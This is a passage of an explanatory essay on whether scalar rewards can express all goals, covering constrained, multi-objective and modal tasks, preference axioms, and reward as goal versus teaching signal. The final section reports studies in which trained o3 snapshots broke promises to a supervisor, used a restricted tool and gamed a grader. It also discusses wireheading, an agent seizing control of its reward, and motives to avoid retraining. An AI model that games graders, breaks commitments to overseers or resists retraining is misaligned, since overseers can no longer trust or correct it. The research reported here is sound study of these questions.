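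Even the best policy depends on the odds of the chance reward, which the agent's memory doesn't contain. Suppose the chance reward is 1 nine times out of ten. Always choosing 1 now has a mean of 1.9 and a variance of 0.09, for a score of 1.54, while choosing the opposite of the chance reward still scores 1. After a chance reward of 1, the agent should therefore choose 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, even though its history is the same in both. The environments differ only in the odds, so a designer has to know them before writing the reward.

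### Constraints on the average

Szepesvári's example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay or move to the right state, where it can only stay. The example has two separate rewards, which might stand for a company's profit and the balance of its emissions account.

| Situation | Profit | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays on the left | 0 | 0 |
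| Moves from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Is already on the right | 1 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize expected profit while keeping the expected balance at or above 0. For simplicity, suppose that γ is 0, so that only the first step counts, and that the agent starts on the left 80 percent of the time. If it moves with probability m when it starts on the left, the expected profit is 0.2 + 0.8m and the expected balance is 0.2 − 0.8m. The expected balance is at least 0 when m is at most 0.25. The best permitted policy therefore stays on the left with probability 0.75, for an expected profit of 0.4.

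No single reward makes that policy uniquely best. The value of a mixture always lies between the value of staying and the value of moving, so either one of the two pure policies is best or all mixtures tie. Memory can't help, because nothing has happened before the first step.

The textbook way to handle a constraint is to add the balance, weighted by λ, to the profit. Moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. With λ = 1, the right mixture is optimal, but so is always moving, which overdraws the account by 0.6 on average. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, every strategy does equally well, but if the opponent adapts, the only safe strategy is to play all three equally often.

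One may doubt whether anyone wants a policy that chooses at random. Szepesvári himself says it is hard to persuade people to accept randomization, since a website that decides at random what each customer sees raises questions of accountability. If the agent must choose deterministically, staying is the only permitted policy, and a weight of λ = 2 selects it, but this halves the expected profit. Szepesvári also shows that determining whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard in general.

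Bowling and colleagues agree that some constrained goals cannot be expressed by a reward, but reply that such goals violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements. In Szepesvári's example, a three-to-one mixture of staying and moving is better than either alone, as with the manager's unpredictable fire drill.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) give a different reply in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They show that an agent can reach many goals of this kind if the reward changes during learning. They treat learning as a game in which one player maximizes the current reward and the other keeps adjusting it. The average of the agent's policies approaches the goal. In a simplified version for Szepesvári's example, λ rises after each round by a tenth of any expected overdraft and falls by a tenth of any surplus.

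| Round | λ | Reward for moving | Best choice on the left | Expected balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Move | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.05 | −0.05 | Stay | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.03 | −0.03 | Stay | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.01 | Stay | 0.2 |

After the fourth round, λ is back at 0.99 and the cycle repeats. The agent moves in one round out of four, and the balances add up to zero. An engineer can therefore use ordinary reward-maximizing methods to pursue the goal. But none of the four rewards expresses that goal, because the first favors always moving and the other three favor always staying. The constraint is stored in the process that adjusts λ. The method supports Sutton's sentence only if "a received scalar signal" may be a different signal in every round.

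### Several objectives at once

Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that if a goal ranks policies by their expected totals on several separate rewards, a Markov reward can represent it only if the ranking follows a weighted combination of those totals.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by expected visits. If two policies have the same expected total on every objective, they are equally good under the goal, so the combined reward must give them the same value. A policy's value under the combined reward can therefore depend on the visits only through these totals. Since that value is linear in the visits, it must be a weighted sum of the totals. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that under certain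 conditions a society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Many natural rules are not weighted sums. Suppose a robot has one box of fruit, two departments want it, and the manager wants the worse-off department to have the best possible chance of getting it. Delivering the box to either department leaves the other with no chance, while flipping a fair coin gives each a 50 percent chance. The manager should therefore rank the coin flip above both deliveries, but under any reward the value of the flip is the average of the values of the two deliveries, so it can't be higher than both.

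Absolute priorities fail in a less obvious way. The manager in the earlier example wants the lowest possible chance of crossing the puddle, and cares about speed only when those chances are equal. The manager therefore ranks the back corridor first, the lobby second, and any policy that might cross the puddle below both. With a penalty of 1,000 for crossing and γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 6.56, the lobby 5.31 and the wet hall −891.9. But a policy that takes the corridor 999 times out of 1,000 and the hall once is worth 5.66, which puts it above the lobby. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy that takes the hall rarely enough will still be worth more than the lobby.

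Knowing the environment doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the designer knows it. Excluding robots that randomize would help. A single building has a finite number of deterministic policies, so with a large enough penalty, every dry route ranks above every wet one.

### Abilities that the agent never uses

Skalse and Abate call their third class modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back.

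Suppose two buildings have the same rooms, but in one of them the storeroom door locks behind the robot. In each building, the robot goes into the storeroom to recharge and stays there for the rest of the day. Its history is the same in both, but it has disobeyed the instruction only in the building where the door locks. Even a reward that depends on the whole history would be the same in both buildings.

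A designer who knows about the door can give a reward of −10 for entering the storeroom in the first building and leave out that penalty in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that for every modal task and every known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking. But if the task's dependence on what is possible makes a real difference, no single reward does so in all environments. They don't consider a reward fitted to one environment good enough, because the designer would have to identify every dead end in advance, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to give agents tasks in environments that nobody has mapped.

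That is a good reason to want a better way to specify such tasks, but it makes them a weak counterexample. They refute only the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the same reward must work in every environment.

Skalse and Abate also outline a way for an agent to learn modal tasks in an unknown environment. Alongside its main task, the agent learns to estimate how well it could get back to the start from each place, and it receives little or no reward for reaching places it couldn't return from. They leave testing this method to later work. The agent would still maximize a single number, but would compute it from its own estimates of what it can do.

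### Whether the agent has to trade off anyway

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) reply directly to Silver and colleagues, arguing that a better model of intelligence would use vector rewards, with a separate number for each objective. They rely more on the behavior of animals and people, and on safety, than on theorems. In a forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, they consider a machine with a primary objective, such as collecting rocks, and other objectives that keep it in line with human interests.

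Separate numbers can make an agent more flexible. Suppose the office robot has learned that the hall is worth 8.10 for its speed and that it crosses the puddle on the second step. With a penalty of 5, the hall's total is 3.60 and the robot takes the corridor, worth 6.56. If the manager lowers the penalty to 1, the robot can calculate the hall's new total of 7.20 without making another trip. A robot that has stored only the total of 3.60 has to learn the routes again. Separate numbers therefore help with learning, but they don't expand what a reward can express, since each penalty gives an ordinary scalar reward.

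Having to choose between objectives doesn't imply that an agent maximizes an expected sum of rewards. Defenders of a single number can argue that the agent has to trade off its objectives in the end, because it can take only one action at a time, so vector rewards only postpone setting an exchange rate between objectives. This is true of any agent that weighs its objectives, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks vector rewards make hard choices unnecessary. But the manager with one box of fruit scores each policy by the lower of two chances, which is not the expected sum of any reward. For a manager with absolute priorities, no numerical score reproduces the whole ranking when both the risk and the speed can vary continuously, yet the manager can still compare any two policies.

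### What memory can repair

Memory helps when a goal depends on what has happened so far. Most of the cases it can't fix depend on something that didn't happen: how likely the other outcomes were, what the agent would have done elsewhere, or what it could have done but didn't. Absolute priority is an exception. It fails only because no finite penalty is large enough.

| Goal | Repair by memory | Details |
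| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs that differ | Full | The robot remembers the kitchen's color |
| Always the same direction | Full | The robot remembers its first direction |
| Caution, as the square root of the total | Full | The agent remembers the total so far |
| Caution, as a penalty for variance | Partial | Memory recovers the best policy if the designer knows the odds, but not the ranking |
| A light in a basement that the robot never enters | None | A random starting room would repair it |
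| The highest profit without an average overdraft | None | Only a mixture is best; a changing reward can lead the agent to it |
| The best chance for the worse-off department | None | Only a coin toss is best |
| A dry floor before speed | None | A penalty selects the best route without memory, but no penalty ranks all random policies correctly |
| Always being able to return | None | A reward fitted to a known building works |

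## The reading on which it holds under stated conditions

The two signs, the wet floor and the box of fruit each needed a separate argument to show that no reward fits them. Bowling and colleagues look for a general rule instead. They list what a goal has to satisfy before a Markov reward can express it, without calling the hypothesis true or false. Hadi describes the list as "seven doors" in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a write-up of a journal club session in March 2026. Two of the seven are choices about what Sutton's words mean, and the other five are conditions on preferences.

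### Sutton's sentence, phrase by phrase

| Sutton's words | Translation |
| --- | --- |
| "All of what we mean by goals and purposes" | A ranking of lotteries over finite histories |
| "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" | Preferring the policy whose expected total is at least as high from some step onward, with a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step |
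| "a received scalar signal" | A number that depends only on the latest observation and action |
| "can be well thought of as" | The reward ranks every pair of policies in the same order as the goal does |

The variable discount also covers tasks that end. If the discount is 0 on the step that reaches the charger, the robot's task ends there, because later rewards don't count.

Abel and Ho find it natural to compare policies from some step onward, but call this "just one choice". This rule can leave two policies unranked even if the manager can rank all histories. Suppose one robot's total alternates forever between 1 and 0, and another's between 0 and 1. Each is ahead on every other step, so neither stays ahead from any step onward.

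### The five requirements

Four of the requirements, or axioms, are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

| Requirement | In plain words | A goal that violates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Serving both justice and mercy, with no view on which matters more |
| Transitivity | Someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. | Wanting an apple more than a banana, a cherry more than an apple, and a banana more than a cherry |
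| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the person prefers. | An unpredictable fire drill |
| Continuity | Any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two. | A dry floor before speed, whatever the odds |

A goal that meets these four requirements has a utility function. The change in utility at each step can then serve as the reward, but this reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth requirement, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

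Their example for γ = 1 has two equally likely histories, and it must not matter which one has an extra step put in front of it. Suppose the robot either reaches its charger or gets stuck, and the extra step is a minute's wait. In one lottery, heads means waiting and then reaching the charger, and tails means getting stuck. In the other, heads means waiting and then getting stuck, and tails means reaching the charger. Charging, getting stuck and waiting each have a 50 percent chance in both lotteries. The lotteries differ only in whether the wait delays the success or the failure, and with γ = 1 the manager must be indifferent between them.

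A manager who would rather delay the failure needs a lower γ, and the coin then has to be weighted to make up for the delay. With γ = 0.9, the history with the wait in front gets a probability of 1/1.9, or about 52.6 percent. If charging is worth 10 and waiting and getting stuck are worth 0, the lottery that delays success is worth 0.526 × 9 = 4.74. The lottery that delays failure is worth 0.474 × 10, which is also 4.74. In general, putting a step t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the difference between their utilities by γ(t):

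u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries meets all five requirements if and only if some utility function, reward r and discount γ satisfy

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the expected value of u ranks lotteries as the person does. The reward is unique except for its scale. Most of the proof is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The new part takes one line: let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and call u(t) the reward for t. Applying the formula again to each later step gives the familiar sum, r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ and so on.

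The manager who wants the two signs to differ violates the fifth requirement, because this manager prefers a blue lobby sign after a red kitchen sign but a red lobby sign after a blue one. Under that requirement, the kitchen step may shrink the difference in value between the lobby colors but can't reverse it, because γ is never negative.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already proposed a similar condition, memorylessness, which requires that the past never change how possible futures are ranked. Under this condition, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything later. The multiplier may exceed 1, so a step can make later rewards matter more, as when a rehearsal ends and the performance begins. Bowling and colleagues allow only discounts up to 1.

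They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the reward from a person's preferences. It takes each possible step, done once and done twice in a row, and ranks the results by preference. For each result, it then finds the mixture of the best and the worst that the person considers equally good. For a robot with 10 observations and 4 actions, that means 40 single steps and 40 doubled ones. If one minute of tidying is worth 1 and two minutes are worth 1.9, the discount on that step is 0.9. The method assumes that the manager meets the five requirements and can make these comparisons precisely.

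### What is proved and what is chosen

The equivalence between the five requirements and the formula is proved mathematics. Bowling and colleagues chose the translation of Sutton's words.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their translation, the hypothesis holds if and only if the requirements do. The "only if" is slightly too strong, because the theorem concerns lotteries over histories of every length, while Bowling and colleagues compare policies only from some step onward. Suppose a manager ranks all histories of two or more steps as the charger reward does, but ranks histories of one step the opposite way. This violates the fifth requirement, yet the charger reward still ranks every pair of policies correctly. Such goals are unusual, but they show that the requirements, though exactly right for ranking histories, are a little stricter than necessary for ranking policies.

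Translating the goal differently changes much more. A goal can be defined as a set of acceptable policies, as in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, with fixed states and only deterministic policies. The reward then only has to give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

| Goal | As a ranking of lotteries over histories | As a set of acceptable policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
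| A light in a basement that the robot never enters | Not a goal, because the histories are the same | A goal that no reward expresses |
| Signs that differ | No Markov reward, because it violates the fifth requirement | No Markov reward |
| A dry floor before speed | No reward, because it violates continuity | A penalty of 10 puts the corridor and the lobby above the wet hall and staying put |

If a goal only divides nonrandom policies into good and bad, the basement light becomes a counterexample and the dry floor stops being one. Independence and continuity are about mixtures, so they don't apply to such a goal. It matters instead which combinations of acceptable policies are also acceptable. Someone who thinks of goals this way can accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem and still call the hypothesis false.

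### Demands of reason or limits of a language

A goal that violates one of the requirements may be flawed, or it may be a good goal that reward can't express. Bowling and colleagues lean toward the first view when they write that no coherent goal can involve preferences that go in circles, and when they presume that people can express all their goals rationally.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a good argument for independence. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin but is hiding the result. You get the option you choose if it landed tails, and the same thing whatever you choose if it landed heads. Your choice matters only if it landed tails, so you should choose the option you would want in that case.

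Bowling and colleagues support independence with a weaker principle that follows from it, sequential consistency, which says that the ranking of ways to continue a history should be the same whether the history is only a possibility or has already happened. People often violate this principle. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when day 100 arrives.

The manager with one box of fruit wants the worse-off department to have the best possible chance of getting it, so they toss a coin, and it lands for sales. Delivering the box now would leave accounts with no chance, while another toss would give each department a 50 percent chance, so the manager should toss again. But before the first toss, a plan to toss again if sales wins gives sales only a 25 percent chance, which is worse than the 50 percent each department would get if the manager delivered after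 one toss. The manager's ranking of the two options changes only because the first toss has happened.

The manager can reply that accounts has had its chance. This is sensible, and it makes the goal expressible, because a reward can depend on whether the robot delivers the box to the winner of a recorded toss. But it changes the goal from equalizing the chances from each moment on to following a fair procedure.

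The economist Maurice Allais devised a case against independence. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in what happens the other 89 percent of the time, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, that difference should not affect what people prefer, so independence rules out giving special weight to certainty. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude more broadly from this case that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, but maximizing the expected square root of the total is risk-averse and satisfies independence.

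Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan take the second view, that the requirements are limits of a language for describing goals. They write that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and they credit it with much of the field's success. But they object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to meet all five requirements, often without asking whether the requirements suit it. They want researchers to stay open to other ways of describing goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes the general thesis that rational agency amounts to maximizing expected utility.

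Transitivity has the strongest claim to be a demand of reason, because someone who violates it can end up paying repeatedly to return to where they started. There is almost no case for treating the fifth requirement as a demand of reason, since a manager can reasonably want two signs to differ, and one bit of memory removes the problem. Philosophers have objected most to completeness.

### Values that resist ranking

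The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball. It has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan use this remark to question completeness. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, or rank happiness against justice. Completeness requires that, in every such pair, one option is better than the other or the two are equally good.

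They treat together two problems that philosophers often separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for values with no common numerical scale, and "incomparable" for things that no relation such as "better than" connects. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, repeats an example of Chang's to show that incommensurability doesn't imply incomparability. Even if justice and mercy are incommensurable, a state policy of proportional punishment does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

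This helps the reward hypothesis somewhat. A specific goal, such as political legitimacy, determines the respect in which to compare the options. Completeness is more doubtful for all of a person's purposes together, which involve many respects. In the journal club discussion that Hadi describes, the psychologist Alison Gopnik cited Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose art conflicted with his obligations to his family. She doubted that he could put both on one scale of preference.

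Chang herself thinks the options in a hard choice are comparable. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics rest on the mistake of recognizing only the other three. Parity violates completeness as much as incomparability does, because the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

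A small improvement shows why parity isn't equality. Suppose the office manager thinks that stepping in the puddle deserves a penalty somewhere between 1 and 5 but has no more exact view. The hall is then worth between 3.60 and 7.20, and the back corridor 6.56, so the manager can't say which is better. Raising the reward for arriving by the corridor from 10 to 10.1 increases the corridor's worth to 6.63, but the manager still can't say. If the two routes had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better route. The manager can still rank some options, since both routes beat staying put and the corridor beats the lobby.

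The neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward at the same session. He said that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that works for both walking on the beach and eating an apple. He added that apparent violations of the requirements might come from the shortcuts that limited brains use. But a common currency for making choices wouldn't by itself show that everything people care about has a complete ranking.

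In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept the theorem but argue that living things violate completeness, because evolution fills many niches and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. This is a weak argument about any single organism's goal. Even if no ranking covers all species, a grasshopper might rank everything that can happen to it. They also emphasize that survival is a pass-or-fail standard, but such a standard still gives a complete ranking, with every surviving outcome above every fatal one and ties within each group.

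### Dropping or replacing a requirement

Without completeness, a designer can use several rewards and prefer one policy to another only if all the rewards agree. The manager with penalties from 1 to 5 does this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes what can go wrong when a system assumes completeness anyway. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually don't let people reply that the answers are incomparable. Someone who has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which the system treats as a mistake. In the paper's model, a robot always lets a fully rational person overrule it. If the person seems to make mistakes, the robot may stop doing so unless it accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants.

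Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranking that meets the three von Neumann–Morgenstern requirements other than continuity has a utility function whose values are ordered lists of numbers instead of single numbers. To compare two lists, one compares their first numbers and moves to the next only if those tie. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that two numbers are enough when there is a single kind of disaster so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe lottery. The first number is then minus the probability of disaster.

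This produces the ranking wanted by the manager who puts a dry floor before speed, which no single reward could do. Taking the corridor 999 times out of 1,000 and the wet hall once scores −0.001 on safety and 6.55 on speed. The lobby scores 0 on safety and 5.31 on speed, so it ranks higher on safety alone. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, with discounting, at least one optimal policy needs neither memory nor random choices, which isn't true of goals with constraints on averages.

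The drawback is that the robot can never accept more risk in exchange for anything else. If every route has some risk, it will take an hour's detour to reduce the chance of a wet wheel by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. Benavoli and colleagues apply absolute priority more plausibly, to obeying an instruction to shut down. If obedience had only a finite weight, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it.

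*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) keeps the first four requirements but applies them to totals rather than histories, and replaces the fifth with a version that has one fixed discount. It adds a running total, called the stock, to the state. Suppose a robot should deliver as close to 10 parcels as possible. The stock starts at −10 and rises by 1 with each parcel, and this number is all the robot has to remember of its history. The utility is minus the stock's distance from 0. Without discounting, the reward is 1 for each of the first ten parcels and −1 for each one after that.

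If the parcels are discounted, some goals of this kind no longer have a reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a reward exists only if multiplying the stock by γ always multiplies its utility, measured from the utility of a zero stock, by the same factor. Distance from the target meets this condition. With γ = 0.9, a miss of 4 shrinks to 3.6, and the penalty falls by 10 percent, as it does for every other miss. Now suppose the manager considers all misses of 1 or more equally bad. Shrinking a miss from 4 to 3.6 then leaves the penalty unchanged, while shrinking one from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces it by 10 percent, so no reward based on the stock and a fixed discount can express that goal.

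## Whether reward is what an agent pursues or a signal that teaches it

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number with two roles. The learning algorithm uses it to adjust the agent's predictions and behavior, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible. Sutton's statement of the hypothesis is about the second role. The algorithm only uses reward to adjust the agent, so the resulting agent may or may not pursue reward.

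### A sound, some cheese and one update

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the teaching with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The sound has a value for the mouse, which is the amount of reward that the mouse expects to follow it. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, corrects this value after each experience. It first computes a prediction error:

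error = reward + value of what comes next − value of the sound

It then adds the error to the value of the sound. In the table, the cheese brings a reward of 1 and the mouse expects nothing after it, so the value of what comes next is always 0.

| Trial | Reward | Value of the sound before | Error | Value of the sound after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
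| 3, no cheese | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Most programs add only a fraction of the error, so that one missing piece of cheese doesn't wipe out everything the mouse has learned.

The mouse doesn't have to want anything for this calculation to work. If it sat in a cage with no choices to make, the value of the sound would rise in the same way. The mouse pursues something only when it uses such values to choose, for example by entering the room with the sound instead of the silent one. Even then, we can't tell from these values whether it is pursuing the cheese or the signal that cheese sets off in its brain, because it always gets both at once.

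On the textbook view, the same signal is both what the agent pursues and what teaches it. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a "critic" that scores each situation and an agent that aims to maximize the total score it expects. He cautions that this agent is only the part of an animal that learns from reward, not the whole animal, and that the critic is another part of the same nervous system. He also prefers to call the score a "reward signal", because neuroscientists use "reward" for objects and events such as a piece of cheese, which an animal can pursue without pursuing the signal.

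In simple cases the distinction makes no difference to behavior. If an agent can try every action in every state as often as it likes, some learning methods are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest expected return. When the agent has too little time or ability to find that policy, the same reward may not work well as both the goal and the teaching signal.

### Rewarding something other than the goal

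Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the measure of an agent's success from the reward it receives. They call the measure fitness because they are mainly interested in evolution, but it could equally be what a designer wants. Fitness assigns a number to an agent's whole life. The best reward is the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across a particular range of environments.

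They tested this on a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. These corners varied from one agent to the next, so each agent had to learn where they were during its life of 75,000 steps. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After the agent drank, it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

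Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended on hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty, although thirst by itself did not reduce its fitness. Many rewards did better than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalized thirst. Agents with a much larger thirst penalty were thirsty less often, but they spent so much effort on water that they ate too little.

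In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it right after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 rewards made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, which an observer would probably have called curiosity, and they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

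Rewarding fitness alone was not enough because the learners were limited. A perfect planner rewarded only for meals would drink anyway, since it would foresee that thirst prevents eating. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that well-designed internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. But the agent may come to treat a means as an end. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, people's reward functions often mix what they ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. The agents that drank too much had a reward of this kind.

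### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

In the thirst experiment, somebody still chose a reward for the agent to maximize. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally won't have their reward as a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a person who was a reward optimizer would rather get the reward signal from pizza without eating any than eat pizza without getting the signal.

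Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Suppose the robot's neural network has equal preferences for picking up trash and standing idle, so the robot does each half the time. It picks up some trash, and the trainer presses the button. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, a standard policy-gradient formula raises the preference for picking up trash by 0.5 and lowers the preference for idling by 0.5. The robot now picks up trash 73 percent of the time. A reward of 3 would have raised this to 95 percent. The reward sets the size of the change, and the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input.

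Now suppose the robot discovers what the button does and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would. Training has strengthened its tendency to notice trash and carry it to the can, not a tendency to seek button presses. A clever robot would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and turn the robot into one that no longer cleans up. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead, which means pursuing the reward signal itself. (The word comes from experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through implanted wires.)

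Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward. His example is evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Selection for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only at a goal square, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. Turner gives little weight to proofs that learning converges on maximum reward, because they assume that the agent tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

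To support his argument, Turner quotes researchers who describe the agent's job as maximizing reward, and he thinks many of them are mistaken about what their algorithms do. They can reply that they are defining the problem an algorithm should solve, and Barto's statement of the agent's objective can be read this way too. Turner's account of how training works doesn't refute a definition. But this reply doesn't answer Turner, because we can't use a definition to predict what a trained robot will do with a button in reach.

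Agents that plan are a more serious difficulty for Turner. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction is pursuing predicted reward by design. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and expects that it would seize control of its reward. He regards AIXI as irrelevant to real systems, and in a note added in 2023 he limits the essay to methods that learn a policy directly, without a model of the world.

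Whether a planner wireheads depends on how it predicts reward. Suppose a cleaning robot plans for maximum reward and can either clean a room, for a reward of 10, or press a button that sends a reward signal of 100. If it predicts the signal, then the signal is what it pursues, and it presses the button. If it scores each imagined future by how clean the room is, pressing the button scores 0, so it cleans.

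Turner's argument therefore shows that reward doesn't have to become an agent's goal, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above all else.

### What trained models do

Later evidence comes mostly from language models, which Turner had set aside. He asked why an untrained robot would think about reward any more than about the color of the walls. A language model can think about reward because it has already learned about rewards and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen those thoughts from the start.

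Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They did this instead of telling it in the prompt what the grader scores highly, because a capable model may suspect that such a prompt is a test.

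Changing one belief wasn't enough either, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

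| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style. On average over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law, while their choices between those three changed comparatively little. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also strengthened the effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points.

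This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about what its grader rewards, at least before safety training and on tasks like these. It is weaker evidence that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the promise test, the late snapshot broke its word in order to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, gives an example closer to Turner's test, though the researchers picked it by hand. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late snapshot answered 4.

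The measurement also can't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or want approval so that nobody retrains it and changes its other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might care about the reward for the whole task, about whatever strengthens its current action, or about remaining in use. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the first two of these motives lead to the same behavior. A model that wants to remain in use would give up reward if that helped it stay in use. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) concludes of late o3's motive that "we can't tell what it is", though some people who saw the model's reasoning concluded that it simply wanted reward.

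### Innate signals and acquired goals

Philosophers and psychologists ask the same question about people. De Font-Reaulx calls it the puzzle of reward. Whatever serves as reward in a person should be simple enough to teach a brain from birth, but also something the person could sensibly live for.

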